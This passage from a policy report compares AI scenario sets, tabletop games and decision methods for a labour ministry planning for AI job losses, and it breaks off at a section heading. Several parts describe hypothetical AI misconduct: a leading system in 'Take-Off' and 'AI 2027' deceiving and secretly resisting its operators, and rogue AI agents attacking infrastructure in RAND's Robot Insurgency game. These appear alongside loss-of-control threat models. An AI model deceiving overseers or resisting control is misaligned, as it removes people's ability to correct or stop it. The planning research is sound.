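| Transformation Economy | Unemployment as high as in a recession | Large protests; AI is the decisive political issue | AI is mostly safe, but serious misuse continues | Two American companies dominate | Countries without leading AI companies lose influence |
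| Take-Off | Even higher unemployment, despite rapid growth | Mass protests; AI companions damage social trust | The leading system secretly resists control | A partnership between the US government and companies controls the best AI | An arms race as tense as the Cold War |

The labour ministry would probably learn most by comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, because AI is equally capable in both. In Augmented Growth, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of the workers they replace find new work. Wage tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises, which starts the ministry's loop.

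However, the comparison can't show what protects jobs in Augmented Growth, because the two scenarios differ on all five other scales. The ministry could write variants that change one factor at a time, such as a Transformation Economy with six leading companies instead of two.

Closed Doors could be a variant of either Slow Burn or Transformation Economy. In Slow Burn, some employers hire fewer people. In Transformation Economy, hiring of beginners collapses in many sectors while demand for experts holds up.

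### What changed after 2023

The office published a comparison of the two sets:

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access from 1 to 2; adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1; cooperation from 2 to 1 |
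| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | – |
| – | Augmented Growth | New |

The new access score for Slow Burn is 2 in this comparison but 3 in the narrative, so departments should check which score they are using.

The scores also mean different things in the two sets. In the 2026 set, a capability score of 1 still means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. Open Frontier's lower score therefore means that progress slows from a much higher starting point, not that its AI is weaker than in AI Wild West.

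Take-Off, which replaced AI on a Knife Edge, changed the most. In Take-Off the leading system deceives its operators, so a department that used the old scenario to plan for powerful but fairly safe AI can't just change the name. The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The proportion of good and bad futures in the set is therefore an editorial choice and doesn't indicate how likely each kind is.

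### What the British scenarios leave out

The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is. It also leaves out any response by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against the same background.

This is reasonable for testing policies, but it leaves the ministry's loop incomplete. The Transformation Economy scenario includes the fall in tax revenue but not the benefit cuts that might follow, because those would be a government decision. It can therefore show the pressure on a government but not what happens if the government responds badly.

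The scenarios have no separate scale for social effects. The office discusses inequality, loneliness and education only under adoption and job displacement, and suggests that departments develop these points themselves. It acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, but trust is only a detail in the narratives.

The office generally assumes that firms will use AI more as it becomes more capable, but accepts that legal or organisational barriers could prevent this. None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption. Both scenarios with heavy job displacement have the lowest score for cooperation, so a planner who relied on this set wouldn't consider mass unemployment in a world where countries cooperate.

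Departments may narrow the set further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be advanced and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This excluded Open Frontier, in which criminals and hostile states use widely available AI for frequent cyberattacks. A health service worried about attacks on hospitals might have wanted to keep that scenario.

### Four paths from the OECD

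The OECD's set varies only the capability of AI. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths, each with a historical parallel:

- **Progress stalls**, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960.
- **Progress slows**, as the discovery of antibiotics did after the 1960s.
- **Progress continues**, as it did for decades in computer chips.
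- **Progress accelerates**, as it did in DNA sequencing after 2000.

Four points on one scale resemble the "high, medium and low" sets that Wack disliked. But Hobbs and colleagues add eight variants, some of which change the kinds of things AI can do, not just how advanced it is. In Forgetful AI, systems can carry out complex tasks but struggle to remember what they learn on the job. In Digital-Only AI, they do well at computer work but remain poor at physical tasks, so the ministry would worry more about office workers than about builders.

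To make the paths concrete, the researchers extrapolate from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at least half the time. In 2025, this length was about two hours and was doubling every seven months. Starting from October 2025, the OECD's assumptions lead to roughly these results by mid-2030:

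| Path | Assumption | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | The length doubles once and then stays the same | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 50 hours |
| Continues | The length doubles every seven months | 570 hours |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 130,000 hours |

Hobbs and colleagues give the last result only as "more than a month", which is sensible because the formula soon breaks down. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings would take only 7/(1 − 0.9), or 70 months, and the task length would become infinite in August 2031.

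The stalled path was out of date almost immediately. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's figure had reached about 12 hours by February 2026, the month the OECD published its paper. It has risen since. Progress could still stall before 2030, but planners preparing for that should start from a much higher level.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, although the experts they consulted mostly described capability levels matching the "slows" and "continues" paths. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* page presents the scenarios as a baseline for analysing AI's effects. The ministry itself would have to work out the effects on jobs and trust.

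### Scenarios for national security

In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop. Its hosts were the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, the 2026 report on the workshop, combine five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possibilities for the number of leading developers. This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios for 2030:

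- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves, but people use it much more widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks and eliminates many jobs, and a breakthrough to superintelligence could come at any time.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more rivals each control a superintelligent system, which creates a risk of war.
- **Hyperpower:** One actor controls the only such system and could use it to impose a global tyranny.
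- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody can control artificial superintelligence (ASI).

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them, so the three-in-five proportion is not a probability estimate. They argue that even a 5% chance of such AI within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan.

They also think people are unlikely to be able to control superintelligence, at least if it arrives soon. They included Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers are counting on being able to control it. Shell's "three miracles" scenario had a similar purpose.

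Cass-Beggs and da Mota distinguish the scenarios by other factors, but list AI adoption, public attitudes and wider political conditions for readers to vary. A labour ministry would need to vary adoption, because the number of jobs lost in Precarious Precipice depends heavily on how quickly firms adopt AI.

Canada's own foresight unit has published another set. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) uses four scenarios to question assumptions behind policy.

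### Five scenarios with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote its set of scenarios for policymakers, with particular attention to Europe. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses expert consultation and morphological analysis to develop five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress levels off, and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems.

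The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* shows how this works in a scenario called Plateau. In 2027, the leading AI company stakes its future on an enormous training run. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors withdraw, and society gets time to adapt to cheap and useful tools. In the other, the system succeeds and a rival develops a similar one that anyone can download. Outsiders remove the safeguards from the rival's system, hackers use it to attack businesses and local governments, and the public turns against the whole AI industry.

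The two endings show that the name "Plateau" is a poor guide to social stability. The name also fits poorly with the second ending, in which AI takes a large step forward. In both versions, progress has levelled off by late 2026, which did not happen.

The four main sets differ in these ways:

| Set | What varies | Horizon | Intended readers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement, cooperation | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | British departments | Likelihoods, British policy, a separate scale for social effects |
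| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability | 2030 | Governments | Effects on society |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Progress, human control, number of leading developers | 2030 | Policymakers and the wider public | Adoption and public attitudes as variables |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed of progress, concentration of control | About 2029 | Policymakers, especially in Europe | Jobs and trust as main variables |

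### One future in detail

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, instead writes single, highly detailed stories. Its best-known story, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 as a forecast. In it, a fictional American company automates its AI research while racing a Chinese rival. In late 2027, the company finds signs that its newest system is working against it, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company presses on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and regains control of the AI, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

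*AI 2027* has two endings, but both follow from the same rapid progress in AI and the same race with China. They mainly explore the consequences of one decision, so they don't amount to a scenario set. A planner who doubts that AI will advance so quickly can't use either ending.

The AI Futures Project published its second story, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. Subtitled *Plan A*, it is mainly a recommendation. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI companies have to make all their research public, which helps governments check what they are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040.

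This normative scenario also contains forecasts. The authors recommend the agreement without expecting governments to adopt it, and they predict what would follow if governments did. Nobody can check those predictions unless governments adopt the agreement.

The AI Futures Project argues that most AI policy proposals stop seeming workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. The group calls this test "scenario scrutiny". The ministry could apply it to a tax on AI profits by writing down who would vote for it, when companies would start paying and what they would do to avoid it. If the law passed after three years and the layoffs came after one, the story would show a two-year gap in funding.

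The authors suggest that few people test their own proposals this way because they might discover awkward problems. They compare the exercise to the US military's detailed planning for a conflict over Taiwan, and ask critics to judge Plan A against other actual plans instead of a vague hope that things will turn out well.

But writing a story in which a plan succeeds is an easier test than looking for ways it could fail, especially when the plan's supporters write the story. They decide how the Chinese government reacts and whether inspectors catch a company that cheats. In the British scenario Augmented Growth, countries struggle to confirm that others are following shared safety standards, and Plan A would fail if countries couldn't solve that problem. Each added detail also makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, even if it makes the story more convincing.

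Critics of *AI 2027* have focused on its dates. One version of the forecast behind it assumed, like the OECD's accelerating path, that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. In June 2025, the physicist and blogger titotal objected that this curve leads to superhuman programmers within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. This happens because the 70-month limit calculated above depends on how long the first doubling takes, not on the starting task length.

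The objection exposes a weakness in the forecast's reasoning but doesn't show that its dates are wrong, and AI has continued to advance quickly. *AI 2040* says that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. A single story can't express a range that wide, because each event needs a date.

### Do the sets agree because of the evidence?

Several structural changes recur across these scenarios. The Government Office for Science reviews evidence on each of them:

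| Recurring change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A few companies and countries gain power | Nvidia has 92% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, but freely available models are only about three months behind the best |
| Routine office work shrinks, especially for beginners | Hiring has slowed more for entry-level and exposed jobs, but there is little robust evidence that AI is the cause |
| Fast adopters pull ahead | About a quarter of British firms use AI, and large firms use it far more than small ones |
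| People hand more decisions to AI | New tools for finance increasingly let AI systems carry out transactions as well as analyse data |
| Rivalry between the US and China shapes AI | Both governments treat AI as a strategic priority, and export controls already restrict the supply of chips |

The evidence is strongest for concentration in the chip market and for uneven adoption, which analysts can measure directly. The effect on beginners is plausible but uncertain. Rivalry between the United States and China is obvious today, but it may not last until 2030.

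The agreement between the sets adds little to this evidence, partly because the writers built some of the changes into their scales. In the British set, even the lowest adoption score means widespread use, and even the highest cooperation score includes strategic competition. The office then lists as findings that capability and adoption will keep increasing and that global competition will continue, although no combination of scores could have contradicted these findings.

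The access scale does allow power to spread. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete to build the most advanced AI. The office nevertheless expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. The evidence for this forecast comes from today's market, not from the scenarios.

The sets also share sources and people. The British, OECD and Canadian reports all cite METR's work on task lengths. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, is one of the 16 outside experts the British office thanks. The British and OECD reports both describe robots that "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the OECD scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British office also cites.

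The Canadian work has similar links. Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027*, the OECD paper and the Brussels set as examples of AI scenarios. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups at their workshop.

Take-Off also resembles *AI 2027*. In both, automated research causes a sudden jump in capability, China puts its AI industry under state control, a leaked memo warns that the leading system is misbehaving, and competitive pressure leads people to play down the danger. The British office doesn't cite *AI 2027*, so its writers may have drawn these plot points from ideas already common among AI researchers.

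Nobody has measured how closely the errors in these sets are related. If the sets share errors, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, as with the simulated experts in the German energy study. The ministry should therefore treat a change that recurs across the sets as an assumption to test, and write at least one scenario in which it doesn't happen.

It should also look for futures that none of the sets explores, such as one in which voters elect an anti-AI party. In both Slow Burn and Transformation Economy, populist parties campaign against AI. But the British scenarios can't show what such a party would do in office, because they exclude the government's decisions.

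## What have tabletop games about advanced AI shown?

In a tabletop game, people play ministers, company heads or other actors in a scenario and decide what to do as it unfolds. Games can therefore explore how the government responds, which the British scenarios exclude. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the American think tank CSIS, quotes a British defence manual that describes wargames as "safe-to-fail environments" for exploring what works and what doesn't. Games about advanced AI have been most useful for finding decisions that nobody was prepared to make, and are much weaker evidence about how AI will change society.

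### How a game works

Suppose the ministry turns Empty Offices into a game. Each player gets a role and a private goal that the others can't see:

| Role | Private goal |
|---|---|
| Labour minister | Avoid blame for the layoffs |
| Finance minister | Keep borrowing below the legal limit |
| Head of an AI company | Prevent or delay a tax on AI profits |
| Union leader | Win a visible concession before the next union election |
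| Mayor of a town losing its main employer | Keep the employer, even at another town's expense |

The game could then go like this:

1. The facilitator, who runs the game, announces that two service companies have dismissed 40,000 office workers in a month.
2. The players ask questions, bargain and choose their actions. The labour minister promises everyone a retraining place, and the finance minister agrees on condition that a tax on AI profits pays for it.
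3. The facilitator rules on what happens next, using written rules, dice or personal judgement. In this case, the AI company moves profits abroad before the tax starts, and the tax raises half of what the finance minister expected.
4. The second turn begins six months later. Half of the workers still have no place, and thousands of people are protesting in the capital.
5. In a debrief after the last turn, the players reveal their goals, explain their choices and discuss what they would do differently.

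A simulation could include the same layoffs, but its builders would have to decide in advance how the government reacts. In a game, the person playing the finance minister might cut retraining, borrow, stall, or ask whether the government can pay emergency benefits without a vote in parliament. If nobody at the table knows, the ministry has found a problem missing from its model.

However, games are much harder to repeat than model runs. A two-hour game with 13 players takes 26 person-hours, so matching the protest model's 1,000 runs would take 26,000 person-hours. The same people also can't replay a game afresh, because they know what is coming. A few dozen games therefore cover very few of the possible futures.

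### RAND's Infinite Potential games

RAND, where Kahn wrote his first scenarios, already had a suitable format for games about AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes "The Day After ...", a type of crisis exercise that its researchers used to study nuclear proliferation and later attacks on information systems. The Infinite Potential series uses this format for crises involving AGI. Girven, a RAND researcher who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per two-hour game.

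*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the format in detail. Ten to 16 people, who need no preparation, face a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world that otherwise resembles the present. In many games they play senior American officials who must advise the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players represent the interests of their posts but needn't imitate any real official. The game has two turns, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second. Afterwards the players reconsider their first decisions, and some groups also work backwards to what could have prevented the crisis. Unlike the ministry's game, this format is closer to a committee meeting than to a contest between players with secret aims.

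The games most relevant to social stability concern jobs and the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. The two scenarios were called "Economic Crisis" and "Business and Civil Society". In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers too fast for existing safety nets to cope. The researchers conclude that the economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government has.

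The designers built severe disruption into the scenarios, so the warning about safety nets doesn't measure how many jobs AI will eliminate. The players judged whether existing programmes could handle that disruption, and a government can check their judgement. In the ministry's fast case, 900,000 people need a retraining place. If its offices can process 20,000 applications a month, the last applicant will wait almost four years, however much money parliament provides.

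Shenk, Girven and colleagues also consider that social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse in the same period. A government might manage any one of these problems but struggle with all three, because each makes the others harder to solve. For example, people who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the government may ignore an order to stop using an AI system, especially if they earn their living with it.

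### When nobody controls the AI

Robot Insurgency, a separate game from the 26 economic ones, shows in more detail what players do when they lose technical control. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

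In all four runs of this scenario, the players argued about who had launched the attack, because the possible culprits called for opposite responses. They saw an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance against Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. A government that had first mobilised against China would find it very hard to ask for that help a week later.

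Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. When they tried to go further, they found that they lacked several things:

| What was missing | Why players needed it |
|---|---|
| A fast way to analyse AI systems and trace their origin | To choose a response, although most of the experts work for private companies |
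| A way to shut down selected systems | To stop the attack without switching off everything, which would require help from manufacturers, some of them abroad |
| A list of the infrastructure most at risk | To decide what to disconnect first, since they had only the government's broad list of critical sectors |
| Secure communications and backup systems | To keep working if the attackers had compromised the normal ones |
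| A plan prepared before the crisis | To find, track and shut down infected machines |

Players recommended developing these capabilities in advance, along with "playbooks" (prepared plans) for using them. They also worried about their own emergency measures, because they expected shutdowns to have large effects on society and the economy but couldn't estimate those effects. In two of the four games, they discussed how the public would react, including whether people would panic or take their own action against the AI.

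Other scenarios in the series led to similar requests. In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, while an American company says it has already succeeded and asks Washington for support. Girven reports that players in the six runs wanted credible technical checks, better ways to work with the leading AI companies and faster analysis of threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on games about AI and biological threats. The proposed capabilities include monitoring the spread of dangerous technology and earlier warning of outbreaks.

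In quite different simulated crises, governments therefore had difficulty finding out quickly what an AI system was doing. This finding is more convincing than a request that arose in only one scenario, although the same organisation designed all the games and looked for missing capabilities in each.

### Why designers prefer a game to a written scenario

Smith and colleagues expect American policy on AGI to develop mostly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with in advance. If they are right, officials need practice making decisions under pressure as well as descriptions of possible futures. Girven describes the aim of the games as "not prediction but preparedness" and treats moments when players hesitate as useful information.

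Games are particularly good at exposing gaps in authority and coordination. A written scenario can leave out how a government would shut down the affected systems, but players have to work out who gives the order, which machines it covers and whether the companies that built them can carry it out. In Robot Insurgency, players doubted that a coordinated shutdown was possible.

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) argues that governments alone probably can't manage the risks of transformative AI in time, partly because private companies control most of the research and deployment. It examines how businesses and civil society could help, including by supporting social stability and public trust. The paper draws on five games, interviews and existing research, so it's unclear how much the games contributed.

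This is a reason for the ministry to invite employers, unions and mayors as well as officials. If only ministers played, they might all assume that employers would give six months' notice of layoffs. An employer could object that no company would reveal its plans to competitors that early.

### Races and agreements in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, including China's, and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to build radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Its three lead facilitators drew lessons from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party collected their judgements by a set procedure, known as structured elicitation.

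In tabletop games about advanced AI, teams tended to race one another, and AI could destabilise the world well before anyone built the most advanced systems. Good outcomes almost always depended on cooperation between rivals with strong reasons to compete. Teams repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Cybersecurity also mattered a great deal, because a lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the technology. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game and force a team to abandon a sensible long-term plan.

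Independent questioning makes these findings more credible than anecdotes chosen by the facilitators themselves. But the findings still rely on what three people, who had helped shape the games, noticed and remembered over nearly four years. A dramatic collapse is easier to remember than an agreement that held. If observers had recorded every agreement and how long it lasted, other researchers could have checked the pattern.

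These games also portray AI as people saw it at the time. They began more than two years before ChatGPT's release and ended in mid-2024, so they are a poor guide to how fast AI will advance or which companies will lead. The difficulty of keeping an agreement with a rival you can't inspect is much less specific to those years, and the AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on overcoming it.

### How players and rules affect the results

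People who accept an invitation to a game about an AI crisis are probably more interested in the subject, and perhaps more worried about it, than their colleagues. For Robot Insurgency, RAND invited officials whose work involved AI or might be affected by it, then added people recommended by other invitees and its own experts. Only 17 of the 50 players in the four games were current or former government staff, and 11 of those 17 were in the same game. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Players like these can find gaps in a plan, but their choices are weak evidence of what a cabinet would do.

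*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes games with players closer to real decision-makers. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. These games are not fully independent evidence either, because they drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which the OECD's scenarios had contributed.

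The advice a group gives can depend on who is playing, even when the briefing is the same. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' recommendations depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Players who expected the first country to develop AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing normal government procedures.

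Some results follow almost directly from how the games were set up. In Intelligence Rising, all the teams want to develop the same powerful technology, so it is not surprising that they race. In Robot Insurgency, the designers concealed the attacker's identity and asked the players how to respond to that uncertainty, and the players concluded that identifying the attacker was essential. All four groups also wanted to shut down infected systems, but the scenario already had the government considering a shutdown. Even without that prompt, four games would be too few to establish a pattern, because if only half of all such groups favoured a shutdown, all four would still do so one time in 16.

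Facilitators have a similar influence. In the ministry's game, the protests in the second turn happen because the facilitator rules that the AI company moved its profits abroad. A facilitator who expected the tax to work might have given the players a calm second turn and found no weakness in the retraining programme. The ministry could have two facilitators make each ruling separately and play out both versions when they disagree. RAND's observers also use judgement after the game, because they list capabilities that the discussion implied as well as those that players requested.

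The length of the turns also limits which dangers players can explore. Robot Insurgency covers about a week, which suits a cyberattack. Benefit cuts might take three or four years to affect an election, and the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could take even longer. To study these slower dangers, the ministry would need turns of a year or more, and players would have to deal with the results of earlier decisions.

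Researchers can separate the players' choices from the effects of the rules by changing one rule and playing again. A proposal in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, favours such "analytic" games, which researchers design like experiments and play many times to test a specific hypothesis. Most games about advanced AI, however, are exploratory. Smith and colleagues plan to run each scenario many more times before judging which policies work best.

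The ministry could try this with 20 groups. Ten would play with a law that lets the government pay emergency benefits immediately, and ten would have to ask parliament first. Suppose nine of the groups with the law avoid large protests, but three of the others do. If the law made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in 50. The facilitators should follow written rules for when protests break out, because otherwise the result might only reflect their own belief that such a law works.

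The same proposal would include AI systems as players, which could make many more repetitions practical. But if language-model agents resemble one another as closely as Wu and colleagues found, 1,000 games between them could reveal less about a divided cabinet than 20 games between people who disagree.

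## How do planners get from scenarios to decisions?

Planners can use a scenario set to test a policy, to choose between policies, or to agree in advance when they will change course. They don't need to know which scenario will happen, but the result depends on which scenarios they include.

### Stress-testing a policy

In a stress test, planners take each scenario in turn, assume it happens, and work out where their policy would fail. The reason for each failure matters most because it can show them what to change. For example, the labour ministry's retraining plan helps almost nobody in the Closed Doors scenario because it admits only people who have lost a job. Admitting school leavers would fix part of the problem and cost little in the other scenarios.

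The 2009 stress test of American banks is one of the clearest cases of scenarios changing a government's decision. The Federal Reserve estimated how much the 19 largest US banking groups would lose in two scenarios, an expected recession and a deeper one. Ten of them had too little capital for the deeper recession, and regulators made them raise about $75 billion. The regulators could act on the results because they had set a minimum level of capital and had the power to enforce it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists financial supervision, American defence and Dutch flood protection among the fields that already plan for many futures rather than only for the most likely one.

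### Choosing between policies by regret

Most policies fail somewhere, so the ministry needs a way to compare failures. One measure is regret:

**Regret = best score that any available policy gets in a scenario − this policy's score**

Suppose policy A is a large retraining programme for dismissed workers, policy C pays employers to hire beginners, and policy B does some of both. Here are invented scores, with the regret in brackets:

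| Policy | Empty Offices | Slow Mixing | Closed Doors | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| B | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| C | 3 (7) | 5 (1) | 8 (0) | 7 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the ministry picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That is B, although B is the best policy only in Slow Mixing. If the ministry considers a score of 5 acceptable, B is also the only policy acceptable in all three scenarios.

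Adding a scenario can change the choice. Suppose the ministry adds a fourth scenario, Locked Doors, in which employers hire nobody under 25 and A, B and C score 0, 2 and 10. B's largest regret rises to 8 while C's stays at 7, so the ministry should now pick C. Adding a policy can also change the choice, even if the ministry rejects that policy. Suppose somebody proposes D, a public job for every school leaver, which scores 1, 1 and 13 in the original three scenarios. The ministry should reject D because its largest regret is 9, but D raises the best score in Closed Doors to 13. That raises B's largest regret to 8, so the ministry should again pick C.

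Comparing average scores avoids this problem, but including near-duplicate scenarios can change which option ranks first. In the original table, B has the highest average, 6, against 5.3 for C and 4 for A. If the set contained two almost identical versions of Closed Doors, C would overtake B by 6 to 5.75 without any new information. A duplicate scenario doesn't change the largest regret.

The ministry could also weight the scenarios by probability. Suppose it gives Empty Offices a probability of p and splits the rest equally between the other two. A then has the highest expected score if p is above 60%, C if p is below 20%, and B if p is in between. Economists who put p at 25% and 55% can therefore agree on B without settling their dispute.

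### Robust decision making

With a simulation, analysts can test each policy in thousands of futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for this, robust decision making, and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Governments usually predict first and then act. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, an influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. Robust decision making starts from a proposed policy and asks in which futures it would fail:

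1. Officials and the people affected agree on what counts as success and which policies to test.
2. Analysts run each policy through a large ensemble of futures.
3. They use scenario discovery to find the conditions under which the most promising policy fails.
4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and run it again.
5. The officials compare what the remaining policies cost and where each one still fails, then choose one or go back to an earlier step.

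Suppose policy B fails in 240 of the ministry's 1,000 runs, mostly when employers hire fewer than half as many beginners as before. The analysts add a clause that doubles the hiring subsidy once hiring of beginners falls by a third, and the revised policy fails in only 110 runs. The clause costs €0.3 billion in every future and saves €2 billion if hiring collapses, so it is worth adding if the chance of a collapse is above 15%. Economists who put that chance at 10% and 50% will still disagree about the clause, but they only have to settle whether the chance is above 15%, which is easier than agreeing on a forecast.

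Even so, a policy can survive all 1,000 runs and still fail in a future that the model can't produce.

### Choosing capabilities for an AI crisis

Mengesha and colleagues use similar principles to ask which capabilities a government should build before an AI crisis. The United States did this for other emergencies in 2007, when the Department of Homeland Security published a list of capabilities it had derived from 15 planning scenarios. This is a documented case of scenarios influencing what a government prepared for, though not entirely for the better. Twelve of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list, and the same scenarios continued to shape it long after the threats had changed.

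To avoid such a skew, Mengesha and colleagues chose four severe types of threat and three either-or questions for each:

| Threat | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do few or many actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
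| AI and biological threats | Does someone intend the outcome? Does the actor have the authority? Do few or many actors have the capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Do few or many actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions give eight combinations of answers for each threat, or 32 in total. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations apparently have no scenario. If more than one scenario fitted a combination, the researchers preferred the more severe one.

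They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government use it in time without preparing? Would the response fail without it? The rater also scores the capability from 1 to 3 for effectiveness and for the harm its use would cause.

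A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The pilot compared five, each of which ranks capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they meet its conditions:

| Rule | Conditions |
|---|---|
| No-regret | At least partly effective, without severe harm |
| Decisive-only | Changes the course of the crisis, without severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | At least partly effective, and costs only money and effort |
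| Load-bearing | At least partly effective, with no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten humanity's existence |

Coordination often helps in a crisis but rarely ends one by itself. Two coordination capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came at or near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions qualified in one of the 28 scenarios (4%). Containing AI systems in use led under that rule, with nine scenarios (32%).

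The pilot also suggests that governments can't improvise much, because 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated generally need preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that had built 11 of them might still fail.

Mengesha and colleagues rightly present these results as a demonstration of the method. Several of the 52 unrated capabilities could belong above the current leaders. The 13 that were rated received at most two ratings each, all from the research team, which is too few to show how much experts would disagree. The team also gave every scenario the same weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the ranking, just as adding a second Closed Doors scenario affected the ministry's averages.

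The rules also produce similar rankings partly because they overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Any capability that passes the "decisive-only" or "do-no-harm" rule in a scenario also passes "no-regret" there, and the "worst-case" rule is the "load-bearing" rule applied to only seven scenarios.

The pilot supports trying the method with more raters, and perhaps taking a few inexpensive steps in the meantime. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators. Evidence beyond the ratings also supports these steps. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 rather than beforehand. Players in RAND's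 games ran into similar gaps.

### Plans that change course

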